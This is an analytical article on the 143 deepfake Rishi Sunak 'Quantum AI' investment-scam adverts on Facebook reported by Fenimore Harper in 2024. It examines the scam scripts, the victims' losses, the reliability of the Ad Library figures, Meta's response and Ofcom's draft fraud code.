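# The deepfake Rishi Sunak adverts on Facebook reported by Fenimore Harper in January 2024

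## What were the Sunak adverts, and how did the fraud behind them work?

The Sunak deepfake adverts were 143 paid advertisements on the platforms of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. They used faked video of Rishi Sunak, then prime minister of the United Kingdom, to promote a fraudulent investment scheme called Quantum AI. Fenimore Harper, a British communications firm, revealed them in January 2024 in a short report, *Over 100 Deep-Faked Rishi Sunak Ads Found on Meta’s Advertising Platform*. The firm had searched Meta's public advert database for the period from 8 December 2023 to 8 January 2024.

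Marcus Beard founded the firm in 2021, after working as a communications adviser at HM Treasury, the Cabinet Office and 10 Downing Street. During the Covid-19 pandemic he led the government's digital strategy against misinformation. The firm sells media research and ends its report by advising organisations to invest in social media monitoring, so it had some commercial interest in raising the alarm. But it also published transcripts of two videos and a full list of the adverts, so others could check its work.

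Quantum AI is the brand name of a fake automated trading platform that takes deposits and blocks withdrawals. It has no connection with Google's quantum computing project of the same name. The Central Bank of Ireland's warning notice, *Quantum AI* (2024), lists the scheme's methods as deepfake videos, fake newspaper articles and photographs of high-profile people.

A deepfake is video or audio made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to say or do something they did not. The adverts relied on voice cloning, in which software learns someone's speech patterns from a recording and then reads typed text in their voice. Dominic Lees, who convenes a research network on synthetic media at the University of Reading, said in Full Fact's *Deepfake videos show BBC presenters promoting alleged Elon Musk investment project* (2023) that 15 seconds of real speech can be enough, and that the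 software is freely available. The forger lays the cloned voice over genuine footage and adjusts the mouth to match. Lees said the mouth often comes out blurred because AI is bad at generating natural teeth.

Celeb-bait is the trade name for fraudulent adverts that use a well-known person's image without permission to win trust. Fraudsters ran such adverts long before they could make the people in them appear to speak. In *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams and Help Restore Access* (2024), Meta acknowledged that these adverts are not always easy to detect, partly because celebrities also appear in many legitimate ones.

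### The two scripts

In the script that Fenimore Harper dated to December 2023, a presenter announces that Sunak has begun a campaign against inflation. The fake Sunak then says that the problem is global and nobody can stop it entirely. According to the script, the government has responded by spending six months and £2 billion on an AI trading platform for UK citizens only, which picks its trades with "an accuracy rate of 91%". Someone who invests £350 can supposedly have more than £1,000 by the end of the day, tax-free. The script sets no minimum deposit, and viewers need only register on a website and wait for a manager to phone.

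The January 2024 script runs to almost three and a half minutes and opens as a BBC news bulletin. A likeness of the newsreader Sarah Campbell reports public outrage that Sunak has been secretly earning "colossal sums" for months from a project meant for ordinary people. The bulletin describes the project as an app from Elon Musk that trades shares without human help and succeeds 95% of the time. It then cuts to a likeness of Sunak, who admits to the earnings. He says he and his circle were testing the app on themselves because they had "no moral right" to test it on the public, and that anyone can now join.

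The offer that follows is far more extravagant than December's. The fake Sunak gives the minimum deposit as 200, at first without a currency and a few lines later in dollars, which is odd for a British prime minister. He claims that a $200 deposit returned between $2,000 and $5,000 within days, and that members can expect 25,000 to 50,000 a month. He also says that there are only 100,000 places and that enrolment will probably close for good in a week or two.

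At least most of the scandal script dates from 2023, although Fenimore Harper treated the story as new in 2024. On 19 December 2023 Kulkarni (2023), writing for the fact-checking site Logically Facts, debunked a Facebook video in which Campbell introduced Musk's "global fight against poverty" and Sunak confessed that "I and my surroundings" had been earning from the app. Those lines are also in the January transcript. Kulkarni did not quote the opening about public outrage, so the fraudsters may have added that later. She also found the original footage. Campbell's head movements came from a broadcast of 24 November about the athlete Oscar Pistorius's parole hearing, and Sunak's picture came from a speech on the economy four days earlier. The fraudsters therefore made the video less than four weeks after the Campbell broadcast.

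Fenimore Harper thought the new script, which replaced inflation with scandal, looked more like breaking news and was likely to fool vulnerable people, but offered no figures comparing the two scripts. Research on social media gives the idea some support. *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention* (2026), a study of YouTube news in South Korea and the United States, reviews earlier work in which posts expressing moral emotion drew more engagement, and condemning other people boosted sharing even when the content was misinformation. However, *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025), a study of six countries, found that bad news in general drew less engagement. A story about a prime minister secretly enriching himself is closer to outrage than to ordinary bad news, so the work on outrage seems the better guide, though sharing a post is very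 different from paying a deposit.

In the December version, Sunak has to persuade viewers that the platform makes money. The scandal in the Campbell version removes that need, because he is accused over the profits and only has to excuse them. It also explains why nobody has heard of the app before.

Scam advertisers behave as if such stories work. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Facebook failed to block thousands of political ads peddling false information* (2024) describes adverts with a banking "scandal" about Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition Labour party, and doctored pictures of European politicians under arrest or injured in hospital. A later fake BBC article, which Full Fact examined after Starmer became prime minister, claimed that the Bank of England was suing him over remarks on live television. *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024) cites 2018 interviews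 in which leading scam artists named fake personal endorsements and fake news reports as their most effective tricks. The Campbell script combines the two by putting an endorsement inside a news report.

### From the advert to the blocked withdrawal

The Sunak adverts led to an imitation of the BBC News website, which Fenimore Harper pictured in its report. Kulkarni followed the link in the posts she examined and found only a shop selling cycling accessories. The shop may have been a decoy, since scammers commonly show moderators and fact-checkers a harmless page while sending their targets elsewhere, but she did not establish whether it was.

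Full Fact had described a similar fake BBC page in October 2023. The page's headline announced that Tesla had launched Quantum AI to help families become wealthier, and every button led to a sign-up box. The page also quoted a supposed customer who had read out their card details over the phone to a "personal account manager", which prepared readers to be asked to do the same.

*We exposed a global AI scam*, Tali Ramsey's investigation for the consumer group Which?, gives the best account of the next stage. Ramsey saw 25 Quantum AI adverts leading to 24 websites and signed up for the scheme. The forms required a name, telephone number and email address. She then received dozens of calls a day, mostly from spoofed numbers, meaning the caller chose which number appeared on her screen. The callers wanted at least £200 to £250 immediately. Sometimes she could hear other sales calls in the background.

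That first payment is small enough to risk, and the victim is then shown an account that seems to grow. A man named Balaram told Ramsey that his $250 appeared to double within two days, and that the callers then pressed him for more. Another victim, Robert, paid £219 after watching a fake Musk on a breakfast show. When he tried to collect his earnings, the fraudsters told him to download an app and pay another $400. He refused. His bank returned the £219, but he lost a separate £250.

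Other victims lost far more. Des Healey, a kitchen fitter from Brighton, responded in August 2023 to a Facebook deepfake of Musk and the consumer journalist Martin Lewis. He says in the BBC's *'I was scammed out of £75k by Martin Lewis deepfake advert'* that someone rang him within ten minutes. He put in £1,000, then his life savings of £5,000, and then learned he would have to invest £10,000 to get the £5,000 back. He took out four loans totalling £70,000 and lost £76,000 in all. His son became suspicious when he heard rap music in the background of a call with the "financial adviser".

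Instead of paying out, the fraudsters tend to demand fees. The Surrey Police and Crime Commissioner's *PCC urges public to Question EVERYTHING after Surrey victim loses £20,000* describes a retired engineer who put in £200, added £5,000 and saw his balance rise to £25,000. When he asked to withdraw some of it, the fraudsters demanded £5,000 in "liquidity" or "security" payments, then £10,000 more for faster processing. Strangers now contact him almost daily, promising to get his money back. Which? (2025) warned Quantum AI's victims about this follow-up, known as a recovery scam. Neither Healey's account nor the engineer's mentions Quantum AI, but both men describe the same kind of fraud and came to it through a fake Lewis.

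Fenimore Harper gathered its own evidence only for the first steps of the fraud, the adverts and the false BBC page. Registration, the telephone call and the deposit appear in its transcripts as instructions to the viewer, and Ramsey's experience supports them. The firm relied on malwaretips.com, a computer security website, for the false balance and the blocked withdrawals, and the site's description agrees with what victims say. But none of the people above lost money through a Sunak advert. The closest case is in the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Doctored footage and hijacked accounts* (2024), whose reporters found online reviews by people who blamed Quantum AI's doctored videos for their losses. One woman wrote that she had lost all her savings, but the Bureau did not report which famous person's video had convinced her.

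### Was Sunak the first?

According to Fenimore Harper, the Sunak adverts seemed to be the first paid promotion of deepfake video of a British politician on a "widespread" scale. The fraud itself was older. On 7 July 2023, *WARNING* (Shaw and Lekarski, 2023) reported on a deepfake video in which Martin Lewis appeared to sit in his office and recommend Quantum AI as Musk's new project, with a caption styled after the ITV programme *This Morning*. Lewis called it the first deepfake scam advert he knew of. Meta told Shaw and Lekarski that it had removed the video and a number of copycat adverts.

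Fake videos of BBC presenters came next. In August 2023, O'Rourke (2023) traced a clip of the newsreader Matthew Amroliwala to a genuine broadcast from May in *Don’t quit your jobs, Brits*. The forgers had dubbed the clip to make him say that British residents "no longer need to work", thanks to Musk. Full Fact reported that by early October a version with Amroliwala had more than 36,000 views and another, with the business presenter Sally Bundock, had 20,000. These were cruder than the Sunak videos. The BBC noted that the fake Bundock pronounced fifteen as "fife-teen" and that Musk seemed to have an extra eye at one point.

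In November 2023, a few weeks before the period that Fenimore Harper searched, Full Fact examined a Facebook video in which Keir Starmer appeared to offer UK residents up to £40,000 a month from a starting payment of £250. The caption called it a government initiative. The forgers had taken pictures from his 2023 New Year address and cloned his voice. The cloned voice kept putting the currency before the number, as in "pounds 35,000". In *Keir Starmer is not promoting an investment scheme* (2023), the charity said it feared such clips would become increasingly common before the general election.

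So Sunak was not the first British politician to be deepfaked to promote an investment scheme. But the Starmer video does not refute the claim about "widespread paid promotion", because it was a single video and Full Fact did not establish that anyone had paid Facebook to show it.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's reporting raises a more serious difficulty for Fenimore Harper's claim. The Bureau dated Quantum AI's faked videos of politicians, including Starmer and Sunak, to between 2022 and early 2024. It also listed the former prime minister Boris Johnson among the people in the adverts. If many of those adverts ran before December 2023, the claim is false. But the Bureau gave no breakdown by politician or month, and Fenimore Harper published no matching count for earlier months or other politicians. The firm's claim is plausible, and it was right to hedge it with "appears to be".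 The Guardian's *Slew of deepfake video adverts of Sunak on Facebook raises alarm* (2024) made the narrower claim that this was the first time anyone had systematically doctored the prime minister's image on such a scale, which is easier to accept.

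## How many people saw the adverts, and who was behind them?

The claim of "widespread" promotion rests on one month of data, in which Fenimore Harper found the 143 adverts on 75 Facebook pages. The firm put the spending at up to £12,929 and the audience at up to 462,000 people. It said the funding came from 23 countries, including Turkey, Malaysia, the Philippines and the United States. The audience figure is almost certainly too high for the 143 adverts, but it leaves out any copies that the firm could not count.

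### Where the figures come from

The firm took its figures from the Ad Library, Meta's public, searchable database of adverts on its platforms. According to Meta's *Ad Library Tools*, a guide updated in August 2023, shortly before the Sunak adverts appeared, anyone could look up any advert while it was running. But in Britain only adverts about social issues, elections or politics came with information on spending, audience and funding, and only those stayed in the library after they stopped running. Meta keeps them for seven years, so the Sunak adverts in this category should remain public until about the end of 2030.

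Meta built this system in response to foreign interference in the 2016 US election, mainly to show who was paying to influence voters rather than to catch fraudsters. The rules reached Britain in October 2018. *Increasing Transparency for Ads Related to Politics in the UK* (Allan and Leathern, 2018) announced that advertisers would have to verify their identity and location before running adverts that mentioned political figures, parties or elections, and that each advert would need a "Paid for by" disclaimer. These rules cover any advert that features a fake prime minister, whatever it is selling.

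The political label marks an advert as concerning social issues, elections or politics, and makes its spending and view ranges public. Advertisers are supposed to apply it themselves, but Meta also checks for undeclared political adverts, mostly with software. According to *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022), if Meta catches one before it runs, nobody sees it and it leaves no public trace, but if the advert is already running, Meta stops it and puts it in the library with a notice that it ran without a disclaimer. The public can then see the ranges for spending and views, but never learns who paid.

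Fenimore Harper did not report who had labelled the Sunak adverts. Several of the pages belonged to foreign businesses that had little reason to register as political advertisers in Britain, so Meta probably labelled many of the adverts itself. If so, Meta had already stopped them for lacking a disclaimer, which seems to conflict with Fenimore Harper's remark that Meta appeared to have removed very few of them. One possible explanation is that adverts stay visible in Meta's Ad Library after Meta has stopped them.

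### Why 462,000 is a maximum

For each advert, the library gives a range for the number of impressions, or times the advert was displayed on a screen. Fenimore Harper's August 2024 follow-up, *43% of Meta Ads about Starmer Contain Harmful Financial Disinformation*, explains that its total was based on these ranges and represented the maximum number of people the campaign could have reached. The January report describes its method more briefly, but its "up to" figures are consistent with the same method.

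If one hypothetical advert had 1,000 to 1,999 impressions and another had 10,000 to 14,999, their combined total would be between 11,000, the sum of the minimums, and 16,998, the sum of the maximums. It would be 16,998 only if both adverts were at the top of their ranges, and the chance of all 143 adverts being at the top of theirs is negligible. Fenimore Harper's report gives no minimum alongside the 462,000 figure.

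The spending figure has the same weakness, and small adverts make it worse. Meta's *Archived Ad*, a reference page for software developers, gives the lowest spending range as anything under 100 units of the currency. An advert that cost £5 would therefore count as £99 in a total that adds up the top of each range. The Starmer follow-up seems to have counted this way, because its totals include 99 pounds, 99 Canadian dollars and 297 Australian dollars, which is three times 99.

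*Ad Library API Codebook* (Franklin Fowler, Franz and colleagues, 2019) defines impressions as the number of times an advert appeared on screen. Someone who scrolled past the same Sunak advert on three evenings could account for three impressions, and someone who saw five different versions would add to the total for each. The number of people cannot exceed the number of displays, so "up to 462,000 people" is correct as an upper limit for the adverts in the count, but misleading as an estimate of the audience. A person who scrolled past the opening seconds also counts the same as one who watched the whole three and a half minutes and registered.

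For comparison, Fenimore Harper noted that the paid promotion of Sunak's own Christmas Day sketch may have reached up to 250,000 people. The fraudsters were therefore operating on roughly the scale of a prime minister's publicity. But both figures are maximums, so they do not prove that the deepfake adverts reached more people than the promoted sketch.

Dividing the firm's totals by the 143 adverts gives about £90 and 3,200 views per advert, but most had only a couple of thousand impressions while some had tens of thousands. Dividing the spending by the views gives about £28 per thousand views. This can't be taken as the price paid, because both totals are maximums and the true figures may fall short of them by different proportions.

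Suppose the two invented adverts cost between £100 and £199 each, or £200 to £398 together. Dividing the maximum cost by the maximum views gives about £23 per thousand views. But the actual cost could be anywhere from about £12 per thousand (£200 for 16,998 views) to about £36 (£398 for 11,000 views).

All these totals cover a single month, from 8 December 2023 to 8 January 2024. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, gives different dates in *Incident 875*, with the adverts starting on 12 August 2023 and Fenimore Harper's search ending on 1 August 2024. The editors appear to have read the British dates 8/12/2023 and 8/1/2024 in the American order, with the month first.

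The entry says that the search lasted one month, but its timeline has the search ending more than six months after the firm's report, which the entry dates to 13 January 2024. A reader who trusted the timeline would think the 462,000 views built up over almost a year. The firm searched only from 8 December, so the campaign may have begun earlier. The entry also says that "over 100" of the 143 adverts impersonated Sunak, but Fenimore Harper found that all 143 did.

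### The copies outside the count

The library can also make a campaign look smaller than it was. A copy of a Sunak video without the political label would not have counted towards the totals for spending and views, and in January 2024 it would have disappeared from the library as soon as it stopped running. Fenimore Harper advised organisations not to rely on the library for monitoring, because Meta had failed to catch several adverts containing political figures.

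The best evidence that Quantum AI adverts escaped in this way comes from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which published its study of the scheme's advertising network on 5 June 2024. Its reporters found 321 Quantum AI adverts in the UK that carried the political label. These had up to 1.2 million views and cost between £15,000 and £31,000. The reporters also found identical videos labelled differently, so data on views and spending could be public for only some copies of a video. They concluded that the real numbers were probably much higher. In the Bureau's separate study of about 8,000 misleading adverts, fewer than 3% had any data on views and spending.

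The Bureau's 1.2 million includes adverts that used other public figures, from Keir Starmer to Angelina Jolie. The Bureau did not count the Sunak adverts separately, so its figure does not correct Fenimore Harper's 462,000. The two counts probably overlap, so they should not be added together. The Bureau also gives a minimum for spending, which was about half the maximum. If the same proportion held for the Sunak adverts, they cost between roughly £6,000 and £13,000. This is only a rough guide, but even the higher sum is much less than the £76,000 that one victim of a similar fraud lost.

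The Bureau found videos tailored to different countries, with footage from broadcasters in the UK and Ireland and from media in Italy, France, Hungary, Poland, Germany and the Netherlands. The British versions presented the scheme as a government initiative. Adverts aimed at EU countries showed Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and appeared to promote an investment platform called European Partnership. A counterfeit website promised €300 a day for every €300 invested. In February 2024, after Fenimore Harper had published its findings, 1,200 adverts mentioning Quantum AI were active on Meta's platforms. The network also had accounts on TikTok, YouTube and X, which the 462,000 figure does not include.

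These studies don't show how many Sunak adverts went unlabelled, but research on Meta's enforcement shows that the number could be large. Le Pochat and colleagues collected 33.8 million adverts from 215,030 pages between July 2020 and February 2021. Among adverts that advertisers had not declared as political, Facebook missed 116,963 political ones and labelled about 72,700 as political. Based on a sample from the United States, more than half of those it labelled were probably not political. The missed adverts all came from openly political pages, so the study does not give a rate for fraudulent adverts on other pages, such as a printing company's. The study is also several years older than the Sunak campaign.

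Researchers can find unlabelled adverts without depending on Meta. For *Facebook Ads Monitor* (Silva, Vaz de Melo and colleagues, 2020), volunteers in Brazil installed a browser extension that recorded the adverts in their own Facebook feeds. The researchers' software identified 835 of about 38,000 adverts from the 2018 election campaign, or roughly 2%, as political, though none of them carried the official political label. Fenimore Harper relied on Meta's ad library and had no such sample.

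Meta's Ad Library has since improved. *Data Not Found* (2026), an index by the Brazilian research group NetLab UFRJ of how much data social media platforms make public, reports that the library now holds every advert shown in the UK over the past year, including those no longer running, and gives the number of users each one reached. This comes from its chapter on Threads, which shares the library with Facebook. A researcher repeating Fenimore Harper's search today could therefore include unlabelled copies and would not have to use impressions to estimate how many people saw the adverts. But adding up the figures for separate adverts would still count some users more than once, and spending remains public only for labelled adverts.

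### Whose pages, and whose money?

The names on the adverts do not reliably show who made them. Fenimore Harper found that many of the 75 pages appeared to belong to legitimate businesses, including Plural Brother Filmes, a film production company in São Paulo, and Binimoy Printers, a printing company in Bangladesh. Neither had any obvious reason to promote a British investment scheme. Fenimore Harper suspected that someone had compromised the businesses' advertising credentials.

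That would make them hijacked pages, meaning genuine Facebook pages or advertising accounts taken over by someone else to run adverts. The evidence is circumstantial. Fenimore Harper did not report that any owner had confirmed a break-in, and it left open whether the owners knew about the adverts, so some could have sold or lent their access. But the Bureau found the same pattern on "verified" pages, some of which belonged to politicians or political groups in Brazil, Mexico, Bolivia and India. Politicians have a lot to lose by openly advertising a fraud, so hijacking is the more likely explanation for those pages.

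A hijacked page is useful to a fraudster because it comes with a history and sometimes a verification badge, and because the owner takes the blame. The 143 adverts averaged fewer than two per page, so Meta would have done little damage to the campaign by shutting down any one page.

The list of 23 countries does not show where the organisers were either. Fenimore Harper did not explain how it arrived at that number, but it most likely used currency. The library records the currency in which an advertiser paid, and in the Starmer follow-up the firm listed spending in 14 currencies, from Thai baht to Uruguayan pesos. Currency is weak evidence of location, since businesses all over the world pay in US dollars. It may be no evidence at all when an account has been hijacked, because the account probably keeps its owner's currency and perhaps the owner's payment card. A payment in Bangladeshi taka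 could therefore lead back to the printer. The fraudsters may have found accounts to use in those countries while working somewhere else.

In the January script, the fake Sunak warns that there is "a catch in this honey barrel", which is not an English expression. Russian, Ukrainian and Polish all have a proverb about a spoonful of tar in a barrel of honey, so the writer may have translated the line from one of those languages. Even if that is right, the line is evidence only about one scriptwriter, or about a template that fraudsters passed around, and does not show who paid for the adverts or collected the deposits.

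It is not clear whether a single group was responsible. Fenimore Harper attributed the Sunak adverts and the fake BBC videos that Full Fact had examined in October 2023 to "the same company". The two sets share a style and the Quantum AI brand, but separate groups could use the name of the same fake platform. The Bureau's evidence that videos were adapted for different countries suggests some coordination, either within one organisation working across Europe or among several that bought or copied the same materials.

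Neither Fenimore Harper nor the Bureau identified the people behind the Sunak adverts, and the AI Incident Database lists them only as "Quantum AI scammers". Google told the Bureau that it had detected the scam in 2023, suspended several advertiser accounts and closed the associated YouTube channels, but the Bureau's article does not identify who ran them.

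## How did Meta respond, and what has changed since?

Meta told The Guardian that it had disabled "the vast majority" of the Sunak adverts before the report came out, and that fewer than 0.5% of UK users had seen any individual advert that went live. Fenimore Harper had written that "very few of the ads we encountered appear to have been removed". Both statements could be true, because an advert can run for days before Meta disables it.

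### When did Meta disable the adverts?

Disabling an advert "before this report was published" is an easy standard to meet. The Guardian's print story, *Concern over AI risk to next election as Sunak deepfake ads appear* (2024), is dated 13 January, so an advert launched on 8 December could have run for almost five weeks and still met it. Some adverts may also have used up their budgets before Meta acted, in which case disabling them protected nobody.

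Fenimore Harper did not explain how it judged whether Meta had removed an advert, and it may have mistaken disabled adverts in the Ad Library for live ones. Meta's reply referred to adverts "that did go live", which suggests that its systems blocked some others before anyone saw them. But the 143 that Fenimore Harper found in the library had presumably all got past that stage.

Meta could settle most of this by giving, for each advert, the time it went live, the time it was disabled and the number of views it had by then. If Meta typically stopped the adverts within an hour, its systems were working reasonably well. If it typically took a week, the fraudsters probably got most of what they had paid for. Meta gave The Guardian no times. Its reply also doesn't lower the 462,000 maximum, since that figure already counts only views the adverts received while they were running.

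### The 0.5% figure

Meta said the 0.5% figure came from "the report itself". The figure does not appear in the second version of Fenimore Harper's report, though an earlier version may have included it.

The figure is probably correct, but we can learn almost nothing about the campaign from it. If 40 million people in the UK used Facebook, to take a round number, 0.5% would be 200,000 people for a single advert. Most of the Sunak adverts had only a couple of thousand impressions, or about 0.005% of users. An advertiser could stay under Meta's threshold and still reach a huge audience by running many adverts. If 143 adverts each reached a different 0.5% of users, together they would reach more than 70%.

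The Sunak campaign reached at most 462,000 people, about 1.2% of 40 million users, and the true share was almost certainly lower. Meta could fairly have argued that the whole campaign reached a small part of the public, but it cited a figure for single adverts, which would have sounded reassuring even if the campaign had been much larger.

TechRadar's *Hundreds of ads featuring a deep faked Rishi Sunak went up* (2024) soon repeated the statistic without its qualification. It reported that the adverts had been shown to over 400,000 people and, "luckily", to less than 0.5% of UK users. The two figures cannot both be right, because 400,000 people would be less than 0.5% of users only if Facebook had more than 80 million UK users, which exceeds the country's population.

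### The rules the adverts broke

Fenimore Harper wrote that the adverts broke several of Meta's advertising policies but did not list them. Meta's *Unacceptable Business Practices* policy forbids advertisers to bait people by using a famous person's image with misleading tactics, as the adverts did with the fake Sunak. It also forbids them to promise financial benefits by misrepresenting a news outlet, as the adverts did with the fake BBC bulletin. Meta's *Unrealistic Outcomes* policy restricts claims of unrealistic results within a set time, such as turning £350 into more than £1,000 by the end of the day.

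Meta has since revised these pages, so the wording may have been different in January 2024. But the adverts were probably never allowed. Meta never defended them, and they broke the older rule that advertisers must declare adverts featuring politicians.

Fortune (2023) reported in November 2023 that Meta would require advertisers to disclose realistic AI-altered images of people or events in political adverts. Meta would label these adverts for viewers, record the use of AI in the Ad Library, and remove adverts that broke the rule. According to Meta (2024), the policy took effect on 11 January 2024, three days after the end of the period that Fenimore Harper searched. It covers realistic-sounding audio as well as images.

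The disclosure rule would probably have made little difference in December. It relies on advertisers to declare their use of AI. That suits a political party that wants to use AI openly, but a fraudster using a clone of the prime minister's voice has no reason to disclose it. Failing to disclose gives Meta another ground for removing an advert, but Meta already had several, and it still has to find the advert first.

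### What other counts found in 2024

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism had the same disagreement with Meta on a larger scale. Its reporters searched five months of adverts featuring 20 prominent European politicians and found more than 8,000 misleading ones, most promoting investment scams. Meta said it had removed "nearly all" of the adverts at the time they ran, but when the Bureau did its analysis, Meta appeared to have acted against fewer than half. Meta had taken down 38 of the 537 adverts posted by the busiest account, which was still active.

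Meta had removed 94% of the adverts that the Bureau identified in the UK, but only 26% in the Netherlands and 20% in Spain. The British figure makes Meta's statement about the Sunak adverts more believable but does not confirm it. The Bureau did not report how many British adverts it found, and Meta may have been paying closer attention in Britain after the publicity in January. The Bureau also chose the 20 politicians because they were already appearing in scam adverts, so its percentages may not hold for scam adverts in general.

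A high removal rate also does not measure how quickly Meta removes adverts. The Bureau wrote that Meta often took days to remove an advert, and the longest-running one lasted 37 days before the account was taken down. The roughly 300 adverts with public data collected up to 300,000 views before Meta removed them. In its study of the Quantum AI network, the Bureau found that new adverts kept appearing after Meta had blocked numerous others, and each new one attracted thousands of views. Adverts cost so little that a fraudster can lose one after a day or two and launch another.

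Fenimore Harper returned to the subject in August 2024, a month after Keir Starmer replaced Sunak as prime minister. The firm searched Meta's library for adverts launched between 5 July and 5 August that mentioned Starmer. It found 595, of which 259, or about 43%, were part of a scam. The scam adverts promoted a fake cryptocurrency trading platform called Immediate Edge rather than Quantum AI, but the method was much the same. In one video, the fake Starmer promises £1,000 a day and says "this is not a scam". In another, a deepfake Prince William declares the royal family's support for Starmer's initiative.

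The firm concluded that the problem was "getting worse, not better", with twice as many adverts as in the Sunak campaign and twice as much money behind them. Its own figures show smaller increases:

| | Sunak adverts, 8 December 2023 to 8 January 2024 | Starmer adverts, 5 July to 5 August 2024 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverts | 143 | 259 | 1.8 times |
| Maximum spending | £12,929 | £21,025 | 1.6 times |
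| Maximum views | 462,000 | 891,834 | 1.9 times |

The August report's summary gives the spending as £21,053, but the amounts listed by currency add up to £21,025. Views came closest to doubling, but the firm did not mention them in its comparison. The spending and view totals are all maximums, so these ratios are rough.

Two separate months are also weak evidence of a trend. A prime minister in his first weeks in office is more topical than one who has been there for over a year. The firm had changed its tools too, and in August it used Llama 3.1 70B, an AI model released by Meta, to give each advert mentioning Starmer a "fraud score". Better detection could account for part of the rise. But the August study does show that the publicity in January had not stopped this kind of advert.

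It also contains stronger evidence against Meta's moderation than the comparison with January. On the morning of 9 August, Fenimore Harper found at least 15 adverts still running with the same text, images and links as adverts it had already identified. Meta could have caught these by matching them to an earlier scam, without having to recognise a deepfake. But the firm did not report whether Meta had removed the earlier adverts, so Meta may never have identified any of them as fraudulent.

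Checking the offer on Google could mislead people further. When Fenimore Harper searched to see whether Immediate Edge was a scam, Google placed text praising the platform above complaints from people who had lost money.

### Meta's income from scam adverts

Late in 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods, according to internal documents that Reuters reported on in November 2025. Reuters also reported that Meta banned an advertiser only if its software calculated at least a 95% chance that the advertiser was committing fraud. Meta charged suspicious advertisers below that threshold higher prices to deter them, which also earned it more from any who kept advertising.

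Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the documents gave a selective picture. He said user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The 10% also includes adverts for goods that Meta bans for other reasons, so it doesn't measure income from fraud alone. Still, a threshold of 95% could help explain how the Sunak adverts got through, if the hijacked pages' history kept their scores low. This is only a guess, because nobody has published the scores Meta gave the 75 pages.

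Reuters reported in December 2025 that Meta had also worked to reduce the number of scam adverts people could find in its Ad Library. The work began in Japan, where regulators were pressing the company over such adverts. Meta's staff identified the celebrity names and phrases people were using to find scams there, searched for them repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent adverts that came up. Reuters found that Meta later used the tactic elsewhere. Stone replied that fewer scam adverts in the library meant fewer on Meta's platforms.

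He has a point, since deleting those adverts did take real scams away from users. But if Meta is quicker to remove the adverts that investigators are likely to search for, a search of the library will understate the problem. There is no evidence that this affected the Sunak count. Fenimore Harper found 143 adverts using one of the most obvious names to search for in Britain, which suggests that nobody had cleared those results beforehand. This possible bias matters more for anyone who repeats the search now and finds fewer adverts.

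### Facial recognition and lawsuits

Meta's main technical measure against celeb-bait is facial recognition, which it began testing in 2024 and extended to the UK in 2025. When its systems flag an advert as a possible scam, they compare the face in it with the public figure's profile pictures. If the face matches and Meta confirms that the advert is a scam, it blocks it. Meta (2026) said in February that its protection programme covered more than 500,000 celebrities and public figures. It also announced lawsuits against advertisers in Brazil and China over celeb-bait.

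The Sunak videos would have been easy to match because the forgers used genuine footage of his face. But Sunak also appeared in his own party's adverts, so a match alone would not show that an advert was fraudulent. Meta still has to determine that from the script, the account or the website behind the link. The technology is most useful for flagging adverts for closer review.

Political celeb-bait continued after the technology arrived. In *The Sources and Response to Scams Using AI and Fake News Websites*, Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues followed a network of Facebook pages that advertised deepfaked political content to Canadians during the 2025 federal election. The number of pages they had identified rose from just over 40 to 83 in a week. Nearly 40% of the advertisers disclosed no location, and none said they were in Canada. The network looks a lot like the Sunak campaign, which involved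 75 pages and a printing company in Bangladesh.

### Ofcom's draft code

The British rules on adverts like these are still incomplete. When the Sunak story broke, a government spokesperson told The Guardian that the Online Safety Act would make platforms remove illegal misinformation swiftly once they became aware of it. The Act covers paid-for scam adverts separately, under fraudulent advertising duties that require the largest services to act against them. Ofcom, the communications regulator, must write a code of practice on how companies should comply with these duties, and has not finished it.

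Ofcom published a draft code on 10 July 2026. Facebook and Instagram are on its list of Category 1 services, as Trethowans' *Online Safety and Digital Regulation in Action* notes, so the code would apply to both. Ofcom's *Overview* of the proposals describes online advertising as the second most common way for fraudsters to reach people online, after targeted messages. Ofcom says the cost of the measures could be substantial but considers them worth it, and that no major platform has all of them in place.

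Several of the proposals would have made the Sunak campaign harder to run. Platforms would have to check that people opening advertising accounts work for the business they name. The fraudsters probably got many of the 75 pages by taking over existing accounts, which this check would not prevent, so the proposal for stronger security against account takeovers matters more here. Platforms would also have to ban advertisers who post fraudulent adverts and prevent them from returning. A ban could lock out the owner of a hijacked page unless the platform can tell the owner from the intruder.

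Another proposal would require platforms to check that anyone advertising financial services is legally allowed to do so. Ofcom gives the example of registration with the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms in the UK. A film production company in São Paulo would presumably fail that check. But the platform would first have to recognise that the advert was for financial services, and the January video was made to look like a news bulletin about a scandal.

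The draft would also give organisations with relevant expertise a dedicated channel for reporting scam adverts and an advert library designed to help them find fraud quickly. Platforms that offer AI tools for making adverts would have to test those tools for misuse. This testing would not have affected the Sunak videos if the forgers used voice-cloning software from elsewhere, as seems likely.

The proposals do not detail automatic detection, the measure that would most directly affect how long a scam advert stays up. In July, Ofcom promised a separate consultation on this for autumn 2026, after it had settled its general approach to detection technology. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), published on 16 November, settled only part of that approach. It recommends detection tools for child sexual abuse material and terrorism content, and defers proposals for "a broader range of harms" to a consultation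 next spring. That group probably includes fraudulent adverts, though the statement does not name them. Ofcom does not appear to have published the promised autumn consultation by early December.

The government endorsed the draft code on 1 December. Anadolu's *UK backs tougher rules to make tech firms tackle online financial scams* reports that it contains nearly 40 measures and that Ofcom will gain powers to enforce it against the largest companies in 2027. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of a company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For Meta, 10% would be billions of pounds, and is about the same share of revenue as Meta itself estimated it earned from scams and banned goods.

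Ofcom's consultation closed on 2 October, and Business Quarter's *Technology platforms face renewed fraud scrutiny* (2026) reports that the regulator is still considering the responses. Ofcom plans to publish its final decisions by mid-2027, almost three and a half years after Fenimore Harper's report. MoneySavingExpert (2026), the consumer website founded by Martin Lewis, complained in May that repeated delays to the code had left people unprotected.

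## Did the adverts threaten the 2024 general election?

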